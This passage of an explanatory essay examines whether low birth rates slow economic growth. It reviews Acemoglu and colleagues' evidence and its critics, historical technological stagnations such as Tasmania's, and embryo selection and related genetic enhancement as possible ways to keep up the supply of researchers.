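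Scarcity can also discourage invention, because a machine that needs a skilled operator is worth less when operators are hard to find. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, scarcity encourages only labour-saving technology, which makes one more young worker less valuable. The effect on total output is:

% change in output = (1 − a/b) × young workers' share of income × % change in young workers

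Here *a* measures how strongly automation reduces the value of an extra young worker, and *b* measures how quickly the gains from further automation run out. Suppose young workers earn 60 percent of all income and their number falls by 10 percent. Output then falls by 6 percent if *a* is zero and by 3 percent if *a* is half of *b*, but it rises if *a* is larger than *b*.

In the model, losing workers could make an economy produce more, even though firms could have automated anyway. A company that develops a technology gets only part of the benefit, so it develops too little, and a shortage of workers pushes it to develop more. If firms already automated as much as was worthwhile, losing workers could only reduce what the economy had left after paying for its machines.

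Noah Smith doubts that a shortage of workers generally speeds up invention, because a smaller population also has fewer customers. He cites a study by Acemoglu and Linn, who found that population growth leads to more new drugs.

### Growth after low birth rates

Rich countries tend to have fewer births, so simply comparing birth rates with growth could confuse cause and effect. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore base their main comparison on births per 100 people in 1950 and growth between 1970 and 2020, since babies born in 1950 start work around 1970. The comparison covers 107 countries and adjusts for income and the numbers of younger and older workers in 1970.

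They make a similar comparison across 722 American commuting zones, local areas where most residents both live and work. They relate births in 1940 to wage growth between 1960 and 2020, adjusting wages for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education.

A birth rate one percentage point lower, such as 3 births per 100 people instead of 4, was associated with 23 log points (about 26 percent) more GDP per working-age adult. Across commuting zones, it was associated with about 15 log points (16 percent) more wage growth. Growth did not differ before the smaller generations reached working age, which supports the idea that their size affected growth.

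The gain looks more like a one-time rise in income than a permanent rise in the growth rate. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that it reaches 22 log points twenty years after a generation starts work, but only 29 after forty.

Income per person may gain less than wages do when birth rates fall. Across commuting zones from 1980 to 2020, a one-point lower birth rate was associated with about 11 log points more in wages, but only 5 more in income per person.

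### Whether low birth rates caused the growth

The estimates shrink as Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for other differences between places. The table shows the gain in log points for a one-point lower birth rate, with the 95 percent margin of error.

| Further adjustment | Countries | Commuting zones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 ± 22 | 15 ± 8 |
| Education | 17 ± 22 | 12 ± 6 |
| Urbanisation or population density | 21 ± 22 | 15 ± 8 |
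| Region | 17 ± 24 | 13 ± 6 |
| All available | 4 ± 24 | 7 ± 4 |

Smith considers this a warning sign, because if differences economists can measure explain most of the result, others they can't measure may explain the rest. He suggests institutions as one such difference, which Acemoglu's own research treats as a main cause of prosperity. A country with reliable courts in 1950 might have had both fewer births and faster growth later.

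Acemoglu and colleagues reply that making every adjustment at once leaves too little information in the main country comparison. When they use two 25-year periods instead of one 50-year period, the estimate falls from 22 log points to 11, which is borderline statistically significant. The country data are therefore compatible with either a substantial gain from low birth rates or none.

The American evidence is stronger, because commuting zones share a national government and the estimate holds up better after the adjustments. But people and firms can easily move between zones. Smith imagines talented workers leaving Gary, Indiana, for Boston after 1970, with biotechnology and software firms following them. Boston's wages would then grow faster regardless of its 1940 birth rate. Adjusting for education helps only partly, since two people with the same degree can differ greatly in skill.

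Some of the study's own results fit Smith's explanation. When every commuting zone counts equally, whatever its population, the estimate drops from 15 log points to 5, so the pattern comes mainly from large cities. In the version with two 30-year periods, adjusting for each zone's mix of industries lowers the estimate from 11 log points to 7, and adding all the other adjustments lowers it to about 3. Large cities might also respond more strongly to a shortage of workers, so these results don't prove that migration and clustering were responsible.

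The finding on total output is less certain than it sounds. In the main country comparison, a one-point lower birth rate is consistent with anything from about 25 percent less total GDP to 29 percent more. The workforce shrinks by about 15 percent in the fifty years after such a drop in births, so output may have fallen just as much. As Smith points out, failing to find a loss doesn't show that there was none. However, the version with two shorter periods is more precise and is evidence against a large loss.

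### Signs that technology responded

If low birth rates leave total output unchanged, something must make up for the missing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that thirty years after a smaller generation starts work, the workforce is 16 log points smaller. Labour earns about 60 percent of income, so the smaller workforce alone should reduce output by 9.6 log points. They find that total factor productivity (TFP) is 15 log points higher by then, which is more than enough to offset that loss.

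But TFP reflects more than technology, so if good institutions caused the growth, they would raise TFP too. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, among 60 American industries, those based in low-birth areas also tend to have faster TFP growth, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

Patents are a more direct test of the proposed mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues look at patents from labour-intensive industries, patents on information and communication technology, and automation patents, which they identify by comparing a patent's text with descriptions of work tasks. All three kinds made up a larger share of patents where birth rates had been lower. Over twenty years, however, the increase was clearly larger than chance would produce only for information and communication technology, and not for automation, which fits the theory best.

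These figures are shares, so they show what inventors worked on, not how much they invented. If a country's automation patents go from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 100, it has turned towards automation without becoming more inventive.

Acemoglu and colleagues also test other explanations. Lower birth rates were not associated with more women in paid work. They were associated with more college education in the commuting zones, but that explains only about 1.5 log points of a wage gain of more than 10. A faster move out of farming doesn't explain the pattern either.

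### Fewer young workers or fewer people

Low birth rates make a population smaller and older. Acemoglu and colleagues separate the two effects using deaths in the Second World War. Soldiers were mostly young men, so military deaths made the workforce older as well as smaller. Civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age mix much.

Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 percent of the pre-war population were associated with 9.1 log points more GDP per person in 1985. The same share of civilian deaths was associated with 3.6 log points less, though that estimate could be due to chance. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of young workers raises productivity, while a smaller population by itself does not. They cite Bergeaud and colleagues, who similarly found that French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labour-saving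 technology.

The evidence from the war is weak. The analysis adjusts only for income in 1935, and countries such as Germany that lost many soldiers also had much to rebuild. In the 18 countries with data on age, the gain from military deaths is half as large.

If the result is right, the push towards automation would level off in a population that keeps shrinking, while the harm from having fewer people would keep growing. When fertility stays constant below replacement, the mix of ages eventually stabilizes. The ratio of young workers to older ones is then lower than before but no longer falling, even though the total population continues to shrink.

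### Studies that find ageing slows growth

Other economists, including Aksoy, Basso and Smith in *Demografie bremst Wirtschaft*, have found that ageing and a lack of young people harm growth in industrial economies. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that such studies usually cover shorter periods and don't isolate the effect of birth rates. In an appendix, they re-examine two of the studies that contradict their findings.

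Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) found that ageing slowed growth in American states. Young people tend to leave struggling states, which makes those states older, so the study uses the ageing predicted by each state's earlier age structure. When the share of people over 60 grew by an extra 10 percent, income per person grew by about 5.5 percent less over the decade. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduce this figure, but it falls almost to zero when they stop adjusting for each state's industries. It also becomes statistically insignificant when they leave out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC. That is a fair criticism, but their own result for countries depends similarly on which adjustments they make.

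Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that already had long life expectancy and low fertility by 1990. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced the analysis and found that countries with a 10 percent higher ratio of older to younger adults grew about 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly. They argue that growth should be compared with the change in this ratio instead of its level, and the effect disappears when they do this.

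The right comparison depends on how research works. Hayashi reasons that younger workers do research, so their number determines how fast technology improves. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that younger workers more often do physical tasks that machines could take over. When they add Hayashi's measure to their analysis, they still find that lower birth rates were associated with faster growth, even among low-fertility countries.

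### Beyond the range of past experience

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde objects that the data contain nothing like today's ultra-low fertility. The world's birth rate fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, and South Korea's is now 0.46. Scarce workers may have encouraged automation when each generation was slightly smaller than the last, but that is weak evidence about a country where each generation is less than half the size of the last. The study reports its results per percentage-point change in the birth rate, and South Korea's rate is already too low to fall by a full point.

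Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their findings describe the past, that coming changes will be faster than any in their data, and that their evidence on technology is indirect.

The economists Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) assess the study in *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* for Science Media Center Germany. They disagree about how convincing the historical analysis is and doubt that it applies to today's demographic changes, but they accept that low birth rates need not cause economic losses.

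Prettner comments most favourably on the methods, which he considers very careful. He finds it plausible that past declines in births did not hold growth back, but adds that the idea is not entirely new. He and two co-authors had already noted in *The Past and Future of Knowledge-based Growth* (2012) that the link between population and productivity turned negative in the twentieth century. He also says that countries make up for fewer births through better education and higher employment, although Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign of either in their data.

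### Why a shrinking world is different

A firm can save labour without anyone having a new idea. If a Korean factory runs short of workers and buys a robot that a Japanese company already sells, Korea's TFP may rise, but the world's stock of knowledge does not grow. Acemoglu and colleagues expect firms to respond to scarcity mostly by adopting existing technology rather than inventing more. Growth from adoption ends once firms have installed every available machine that is worth its cost.

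Comparing countries also can't show whether the world is producing fewer ideas. Suppose Italy has few births and Nigeria has many, and both use ideas from everywhere. If the number of researchers in the world halved, growth might slow by one percentage point in both countries. That slowdown wouldn't appear in the study's results, because the study removes whatever all countries have in common and measures only the differences between them.

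Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless consider their results inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. The results may contradict models in which each country relies on its own ideas, but they do not necessarily contradict Charles Jones's model, in which ideas spread across borders and growth depends on the total number of people producing them.

Between 1950 and 2020, the world's population roughly tripled, so a country with few births could borrow ideas from a growing number of researchers elsewhere. If every country shrinks, the supply of ideas to borrow will grow more slowly.

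Labour-saving machines could still help by taking over most factory work and care for the old, which would let a larger share of people become researchers. But that would only delay the shortage of researchers, unless machines did the research as well.

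## Past stagnations and how they ended

Technology has stalled before, often for centuries, and in Tasmania for perhaps ten thousand years. Most of these stalls were regional, and most ended when people, machines or ideas arrived from outside, so a worldwide stagnation could not end the same way.

### Regions that lost contact with each other

When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then developed with almost no contact for more than 11,000 years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) treats this as a natural experiment. If ideas come from people and everyone in a region can use them, the most populous region should advance fastest.

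In 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians did so with fewer tools. If size made no difference, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. Kremer also mentions Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Including the island makes the chance 1 in 120.

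In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people, so population density reflects the level of technology. He fits the model to the Old World and uses it to predict the other three regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | used to fit the model |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.06 |
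| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.03 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but predicts only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Four regions are also a very small sample. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the Old World might have led even if population had no effect on invention.

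Britain is a milder case. It fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought farming about 1,500 years later, and others brought metalworking around 2300 BC.

### How a small group can lose a skill

A small population should invent slowly, but that doesn't explain why it would give up tools it already had. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes an explanation based on how people learn. He supposes that everyone in a group tries to copy its best toolmaker. Most copies are worse than the original because learners miss details or misremember them. A few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

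A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement, so its best learner is likely to be better. If that learner's gain outweighs the usual loss from copying, the skill improves from one generation to the next. Otherwise it decays. With L for the typical loss from copying, S for how widely the copies vary and N for the number of learners, the formula is:

change in average skill per generation = −L + S × (0.577 + ln N)

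Suppose a tool is hard to copy, so that L is 8 when S is 1. A group of 4,000 learners improves by about 0.9 per generation, while a group of 800 gets worse by about 0.7. A group needs roughly 1,700 learners to keep the skill. If L is only 5, about 80 learners are enough, so both groups keep improving. A drop from 4,000 learners to 800 can therefore destroy a difficult craft but leave a simple one intact.

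Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners. He starts from 4,000 people, leaves out children and older adults, and counts only one sex because men and women did different work. Nobody has measured L or S for real tools. The population is also uncertain, with estimates from the 1830s and 1840s ranging from about 2,000 to 20,000. A population of 20,000 would have included about 4,000 learners, enough to sustain the difficult tool in the example.

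### What Tasmania lost

People were living in Tasmania at least 41,600 years ago, and a land bridge joined it to Australia until about 12,000 years ago, according to Archaeology's *First People Arrived in Tasmania 41,000 Years Ago* (2024). Bone tools became rarer long after the separation. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappear from the record. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about two dozen kinds of tool, while Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

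The climate is an unlikely explanation. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or colder climate and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, nets, sewn canoes and arrows that took 14 steps to make. There were at least twice as many of them, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north, which fits Henrich's model.

Some archaeologists reject this account. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it to a point, and Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Fish bones also vanish from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, but some archaeologists think the earlier ones came from the stomachs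 of seals. Kremer lists fire-making among the skills Tasmanians lacked, but Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, finds that the archaeologist who claimed they had lost it had no archaeological evidence.

Many of the tools that Tasmanians lacked may also have been invented on the Australian mainland and never reached them. In that case, they lacked these tools because isolation kept new ideas out, not because they had forgotten old ones.

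Researchers dispute the model itself. Vaesen and colleagues show that group size stops mattering if children learn only from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the effect returns if people even occasionally copy the most skilled, with the same threshold but slower change. Six of the eight studies that compared population with other possible causes of complex tools found no effect of population. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies count the members of each group but ignore the neighbours they learn from. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because there is no record of how often prehistoric neighbours met. Laboratory experiments, in which larger groups accumulate more skill, support the model more directly.

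British colonists arrived in Tasmania in 1803, but contact did not rescue the islanders. Violence and disease killed most of them within a few decades. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls this an "abrupt destruction by the modern world." The islanders' descendants, the Palawa, live in Tasmania today.

### Four stalls in literate societies

Larger societies with writing have also stalled, though historians disagree about how completely.

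| Place | What stalled | Roughly when | What helped to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe after Rome | Building, manufacturing and trade | 400 to 1000 | New farming methods, then learning from the Islamic world and Byzantium |
| China after the Song dynasty | Major inventions and income per person | 1300 to the 1800s or later | Foreign pressure and imported technology |
| The Islamic world | Scientific discovery | From some time between 1100 and 1500 to the 1800s | European machines, books and schools |
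| Tokugawa Japan | Access to foreign technology | 1630s to 1850s | American warships, then deliberate borrowing |

Archaeologists find physical evidence of decline in western Europe after Roman rule collapsed, with fewer tiled roofs, coins and mass-produced pots from the following centuries. But the eastern half of the empire survived, and the west's recovery began partly from within, as farmers gradually took up heavier ploughs and water mills. In the twelfth century, scholars in Spain and Sicily translated Greek and Arabic books into Latin, which restored much of the knowledge western Europe had lost and added a good deal that was new to it.

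Song China (960–1279) had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Edwards (2013) argues in *Economic Revolution* that an economic revolution began there centuries before England's. By Kremer's figures, China's population then fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, during the Mongol conquests. The population later recovered, but China did not industrialise. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, counts the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) among the great periods of pre-industrial growth, so not all of this period was stagnant. After Britain defeated China in 1842, Chinese officials began to import Western arms and machinery, but incomes did not grow rapidly until the late twentieth century.

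Scholars in and around medieval Baghdad made major advances in algebra, optics and medicine. The end of this period is hard to date, because astronomers did outstanding work at Maragha in Persia in the thirteenth century and at Samarkand in the fifteenth. The slowdown is clearer by comparison with Europe, where discoveries multiplied after 1600. In the nineteenth century, Ottoman and Egyptian rulers bought European machines and founded technical schools, and Egypt sent students to Paris.

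Of these cases, Japan's was shaped most by policy, because its rulers restricted foreign contact. Government censuses counted about as many commoners in 1846 as in 1721. But farming and crafts improved, literacy spread, and some scholars learned European medicine from Dutch books. Once Japan opened, it caught up quickly. A new government took power in 1868, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad, and the first railway opened in 1872.

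### Bursts of growth that faded

Jack Goldstone, a sociologist at George Mason University, thinks that most earlier societies had occasional periods of growth but were not on the way to modern growth. A group of new techniques would raise output for a few decades. Once everyone had adopted them, no comparable advances followed, and a growing population used up any further gains. People usually kept the new techniques, so income often stayed near its new level for generations. Goldstone's *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) lists Rome in the second century, Song China and Baghdad under the caliphs as examples.

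The Dutch province of Holland has much better records. Income per person there rose by about 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s, as the Dutch improved their ships, windmills and farms. It then dipped and did not return to its 1590s level until the 1760s, and in the first years of the nineteenth century it was only 4 percent above that level. The Dutch had printing, widespread literacy and overseas trade throughout, so those advantages alone do not keep growth going.

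England's growth was also uneven. Nearly all its growth in income per person between 1270 and 1750 came in 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, when its population was falling, which left more farmland for each person. Other economic historians interpret the same Dutch and English figures as a long, gradual rise that led into the Industrial Revolution. Both interpretations have some support, since each burst of growth could start from the income level at which the previous one ended.

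In Goldstone's account, growth has usually stopped. He attributes the change after 1800 to engines that ran on fossil fuels and to a British culture in which craftsmen and entrepreneurs understood experimental science. He thinks this combination was unlikely to arise elsewhere.

### Why growth continued in Europe

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, also emphasises the link between science and craft. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew only how, so they often could not tell which improvements were possible. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) recounts that some spent years on perpetual motion machines or on trying to turn metals into gold.

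From the seventeenth century onwards, science and technology increasingly helped each other. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025) traces the steam engine back to Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643 and Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump. Technology also helped science, as when Joseph Jackson Lister built a microscope lens in 1830 that removed much of the blur and false colour, so researchers could see bacteria clearly.

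Skilled craftsmen turned these ideas into working machines, and society had to let the machines replace older trades. Mokyr points out that Parliament gave established interests fewer ways to block change than before.

His account doesn't fit every invention. As Econlib notes, a tinkerer invented the spinning jenny, one of the best-known machines of the period, without using scientific theory. Science may therefore better explain why growth lasted than why it began. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) cautions that economists have not yet fully explained growth from innovation.

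Mokyr is optimistic about future technology because he thinks new scientific tools can keep bringing harder discoveries within reach, though he accepts that growth from adding machines, expanding trade or improving institutions eventually runs out. But population grew along with science, from 900 million people in 1800 to 5.3 billion in 1990 by Kremer's figures. The history therefore cannot show how much of the economic growth came from better tools and how much from more people using them. Nobody has yet seen whether the process continues while the world's population shrinks.

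### A stagnation with no outside

A region can borrow better technology only if another region has moved ahead. Suppose one region stalls at a technology level of 100 while another reaches 300. The first can triple its level without inventing anything. But if every region stops inventing, none can get past 300 by copying. Poor countries could still catch up with rich ones for decades, but the most advanced technology would not improve.

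Falling fertility could produce a stall of this kind because it affects nearly every country. Mokyr, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), says that "practically no part of humanity is exempt" from the effects of demographic change and climate change. He still expects people to adapt, because urgent problems lead inventors to focus on solutions. He worries more that governments and companies will recognise the danger too late.

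Humanity as a whole has recovered from every earlier setback without outside help. Kremer roughly estimates that world population was 190 million in both AD 200 and AD 400. It was 360 million in 1200 and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. By 1500 it had reached 425 million. Because technology limited how many people the world could feed, these pauses in population growth are the closest thing on record to a worldwide stagnation.

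Past stagnations are a poor guide to a decline caused by low fertility. Medieval families had many children, so populations grew again once the wars and plagues eased. Today the population can shrink without anyone dying early, and its recovery depends on people having more children rather than on a disaster ending.

### Records, literacy and rival states

Today's world has protections against losing knowledge that earlier societies lacked. In Henrich's model, learners can copy only people who are alive. Books and films let people copy someone who died long ago, so a skill can survive a generation without a great expert. Western Europeans relied on copies kept elsewhere to recover Greek science. Now libraries and data centres in many countries hold the same works, and billions of people can read them.

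The world also probably has too many people for a general loss of skill to happen for a long time. Even in the 1.2-child scenario of Spears and colleagues, more people are alive in 2340 than in 1800, when far fewer people could read and industrial growth was just beginning.

The danger is greater for rare skills that people learn mainly through practice, such as those needed to run a chip factory. If the number of people with such a skill fell from 4,000 to 800, Henrich's formula could apply to them as it might have applied to Tasmanian toolmakers. Longer training could make up for some of the loss, as Vaesen and colleagues point out about small societies in general. But records and training mainly preserve what people already know, so they protect against collapse more than against stagnation.

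Competition between states could help produce new ideas. In the 1430s the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages, and no rival Chinese ruler could take them over. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he went to Spain. Mokyr thinks such competition has helped science, and that scientists also need to be free to move wherever they can work best. He calls it a "knife-edge problem" because the same rivalry can lead to disasters such as World War I.

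Rivalry between countries helps most when one government holds research back and others do not. It helps less when every country is short of young people, since a scientist who moves from Italy to America does not add to the world's supply of scientists. But governments can try different ways to raise birth rates or to get more research from the people they have. If one country succeeded, the others could learn from it, as Japan learned from Europe and America after 1868.

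## Embryo selection and genetic enhancement as a remedy

Fewer births need not mean fewer researchers if a larger share of children grow up able to do frontier research. Better schools could raise that share. So could embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. American companies already sell this service.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expect selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over 50 years. They expect very large changes if laboratories also learn to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

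### How parents would choose an embryo

Embryo selection begins with IVF. A woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, a doctor collects them, and a laboratory fertilises them. It then takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA at many points where people commonly differ. Embryos from the same couple differ because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes.

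Clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases for more than two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of variants contribute to it. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many such variants, weighting each by how strongly it correlates with higher test results in studies of hundreds of thousands of people. If one variant has a weight of 0.2 points per copy and another 0.1, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.5 points from these two variants.

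The parents see the scores and choose an embryo, and the doctor transfers it to the womb. If it fails to implant, they try the next best.

### How much selection can add

The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

gain = expected top score among n embryos × correlation of the score with the trait × spread among siblings

The first term is in standard deviations. The best of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. Half of the variation in a polygenic score lies within families, so the spread to use is 15 divided by the square root of 2, or 10.6. A score that explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.316 with it, the square root of 0.10. For ten embryos:

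1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6 = about 5 IQ points

A score that explains 20 percent of the variance raises the gain to 7.3 points. Doubling the number of embryos to 20 instead raises it to only 6.3.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, calculated smaller gains because the score they used explained only about 4 percent of the variance in IQ. They simulated embryos from the DNA of Greek air force conscripts and found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from five, the typical number in an IVF cycle.

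They then checked how selection would have worked in 28 large families whose children were already adults. They used height, which genes predict better than they predict IQ. The average gain matched the formula, but the child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only 7 families. In 5 families, that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

This uncertainty matters a great deal to a couple who want one clever child. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis of the field, notes that one person's results can differ by 8 points between two tests, which is more than a simulated gain of about 6 points. But only the average gain matters for the supply of researchers, because luck cancels out over millions of births.

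Losses during IVF are a bigger problem because they lower the average itself. Some embryos have abnormal chromosomes, do not survive freezing or fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents often cannot have a child from the embryo they ranked first. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 3 points in theory, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for two groups of real IVF patients. Losses on that scale would shrink a 5-point gain to about 1 point. Younger couples would lose less. Karavani and colleagues report that 35 percent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 percent when she is 40.

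### Whether the scores work between siblings

A polygenic score can predict well among unrelated people and still be of little use for choosing an embryo. For example, a variant that is common in a prosperous group whose children go to good schools will correlate with high test results even if it has no effect on the brain. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so the part of the prediction that reflects upbringing cannot help the couple choose. The article *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore argues that companies should test their scores on pairs of siblings.

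The evidence from siblings is mixed. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a marked drop in predictive power within families. A newer commercial score lost less of its predictive power. Its correlation with a short reasoning test is 0.41 among unrelated British adults and 0.36 between siblings. The test takes only a few minutes and measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for this raises the sibling correlation to about 0.45. That would mean a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. But the developer keeps its method secret, so other geneticists cannot rebuild the score to check it.

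Companies' advertising can make the gain look larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus, an American startup, projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the American advertising watchdog found in September 2026 that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. The company plans to appeal.

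### More people at the top of a smaller generation

A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people far above the average. About 0.135 percent of people have an IQ above 145. If every child in a generation gained 5 points, that share would rise to 0.38 percent, or 2.8 times as many. The share above 130 would double, and the share above 160 would nearly quadruple. Selection also makes children slightly more alike, which would lower the 2.8-fold increase to about 2.5-fold.

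If only 10 percent of children gained the 5 points, the share above 145 would be only 1.2 times as large. The table applies both figures to a generation 40 percent of its original size, roughly the result of a century at a fertility rate of 1.56.

| Generation | Children | Number above IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 100 million | 135,000 |
| Shrunk, no selection | 40 million | 54,000 |
| Shrunk, 10 percent gain 5 points | 40 million | 64,000 |
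| Shrunk, all gain 5 points | 40 million | 153,000 |

Universal selection would more than make up for the missing births. Selection by a tenth of parents would make up for about 17 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, use in the United States would probably never much exceed 10 percent because IVF is so burdensome. If losses during IVF cut the gain to 1 IQ point, the share of people with IQs above 145 would grow to only 1.2 times its current size, even if every parent took part.

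The gains could add up across generations, since selected children pass on the variants they inherited. If every parent used selection and it added 5 IQ points per generation, two generations would raise the average by 10 points and the share of people above 145 about sevenfold, but this would take about 60 years.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

A woman's supply of eggs limits how many embryos a couple can choose from. If laboratories could turn skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into eggs, a couple could have hundreds of embryos without the hormones and surgery that egg retrieval requires.

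The table compares gains from a score that explains 10 percent of the variance with the figures that Shulman and Bostrom published.

| Selection | Gain with a 10 percent score | Shulman and Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, five rounds | not calculated | under 65 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | not calculated | under 130 |

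Their figures for a single round are more than twice as high because they assume a much better score. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they set the spread among siblings at 7.5 points and assume the score predicts all of it. That is equivalent to explaining half the variance in IQ, far more than any score does today.

Selecting from even a hundred embryos does not help very much, because each further gain requires a rarer combination of genes. *How to Make Superbabies*, an article by advocates of genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from 10 embryos, 10.5 from 100 and only 11.5 from 200.

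The last two rows of the table describe repeated selection, which avoids this limit. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, and combine those to make the next set of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that each round would take six months or less. Five rounds would then take at most two and a half years, whereas five human generations take more than a century. The gains accumulate because each round starts from better parents and reshuffles their genes.

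Repeated selection could affect the supply of researchers even if very few people used it. If it added 50 IQ points and accounted for one birth in a thousand, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by almost half. Ordinary selection would raise that number by less than a fifth even at 10 percent uptake, which is a hundred times as many users.

The largest of these numbers should not be taken literally. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and a gain of 130 points would put someone above everyone they could be ranked against. The weights also come from people within the normal range, and nobody knows whether the genetic effects remain additive so far outside it.

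The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Repeated crossing causes inbreeding unless the laboratory starts with many donors or uses part of its selection to remove harmful variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the process, though that cost could be spread over many children.

All of this depends on making healthy human eggs and sperm. Scientists have made healthy mouse eggs and sperm, but not human ones. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University fertilised eggs that contained the nuclei of skin cells, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a median forecast of 2033 from the prediction website Metaculus for the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm. Repeated selection would take longer, because the cells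 would have to go through the process several times without accumulating damage.

### Editing and cloning

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain doesn't depend on how many embryos a couple has. But editing requires knowing which variants actually affect intelligence. A variant can predict intelligence merely because it lies close to one that affects it, and people usually inherit the two together. Such a variant is still useful for ranking embryos, but editing it would not raise intelligence.

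Each correct edit would also raise IQ very little. If an edit added a fifth of a point, matching the 5 points from selection would take 25 edits, and each could damage DNA elsewhere in the embryo. Children have already been born from edited embryos, but those embryos had far fewer edits.

Cloning doesn't require knowing which genetic variants affect intelligence. A laboratory would put the DNA of an outstanding scientist into an egg, and the child would be like the scientist's much younger identical twin. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that clones of the most able people alive would average 45 to 60 IQ points above the population mean, somewhat below the donors, because clones don't inherit the donors' upbringing and luck. It still predicts that almost nobody will use cloning, which is illegal in many countries. A clone has at most one genetic parent in the family that raises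 it, and researchers have hardly studied the safety of human cloning.

### Who would use selection, and under what pressure

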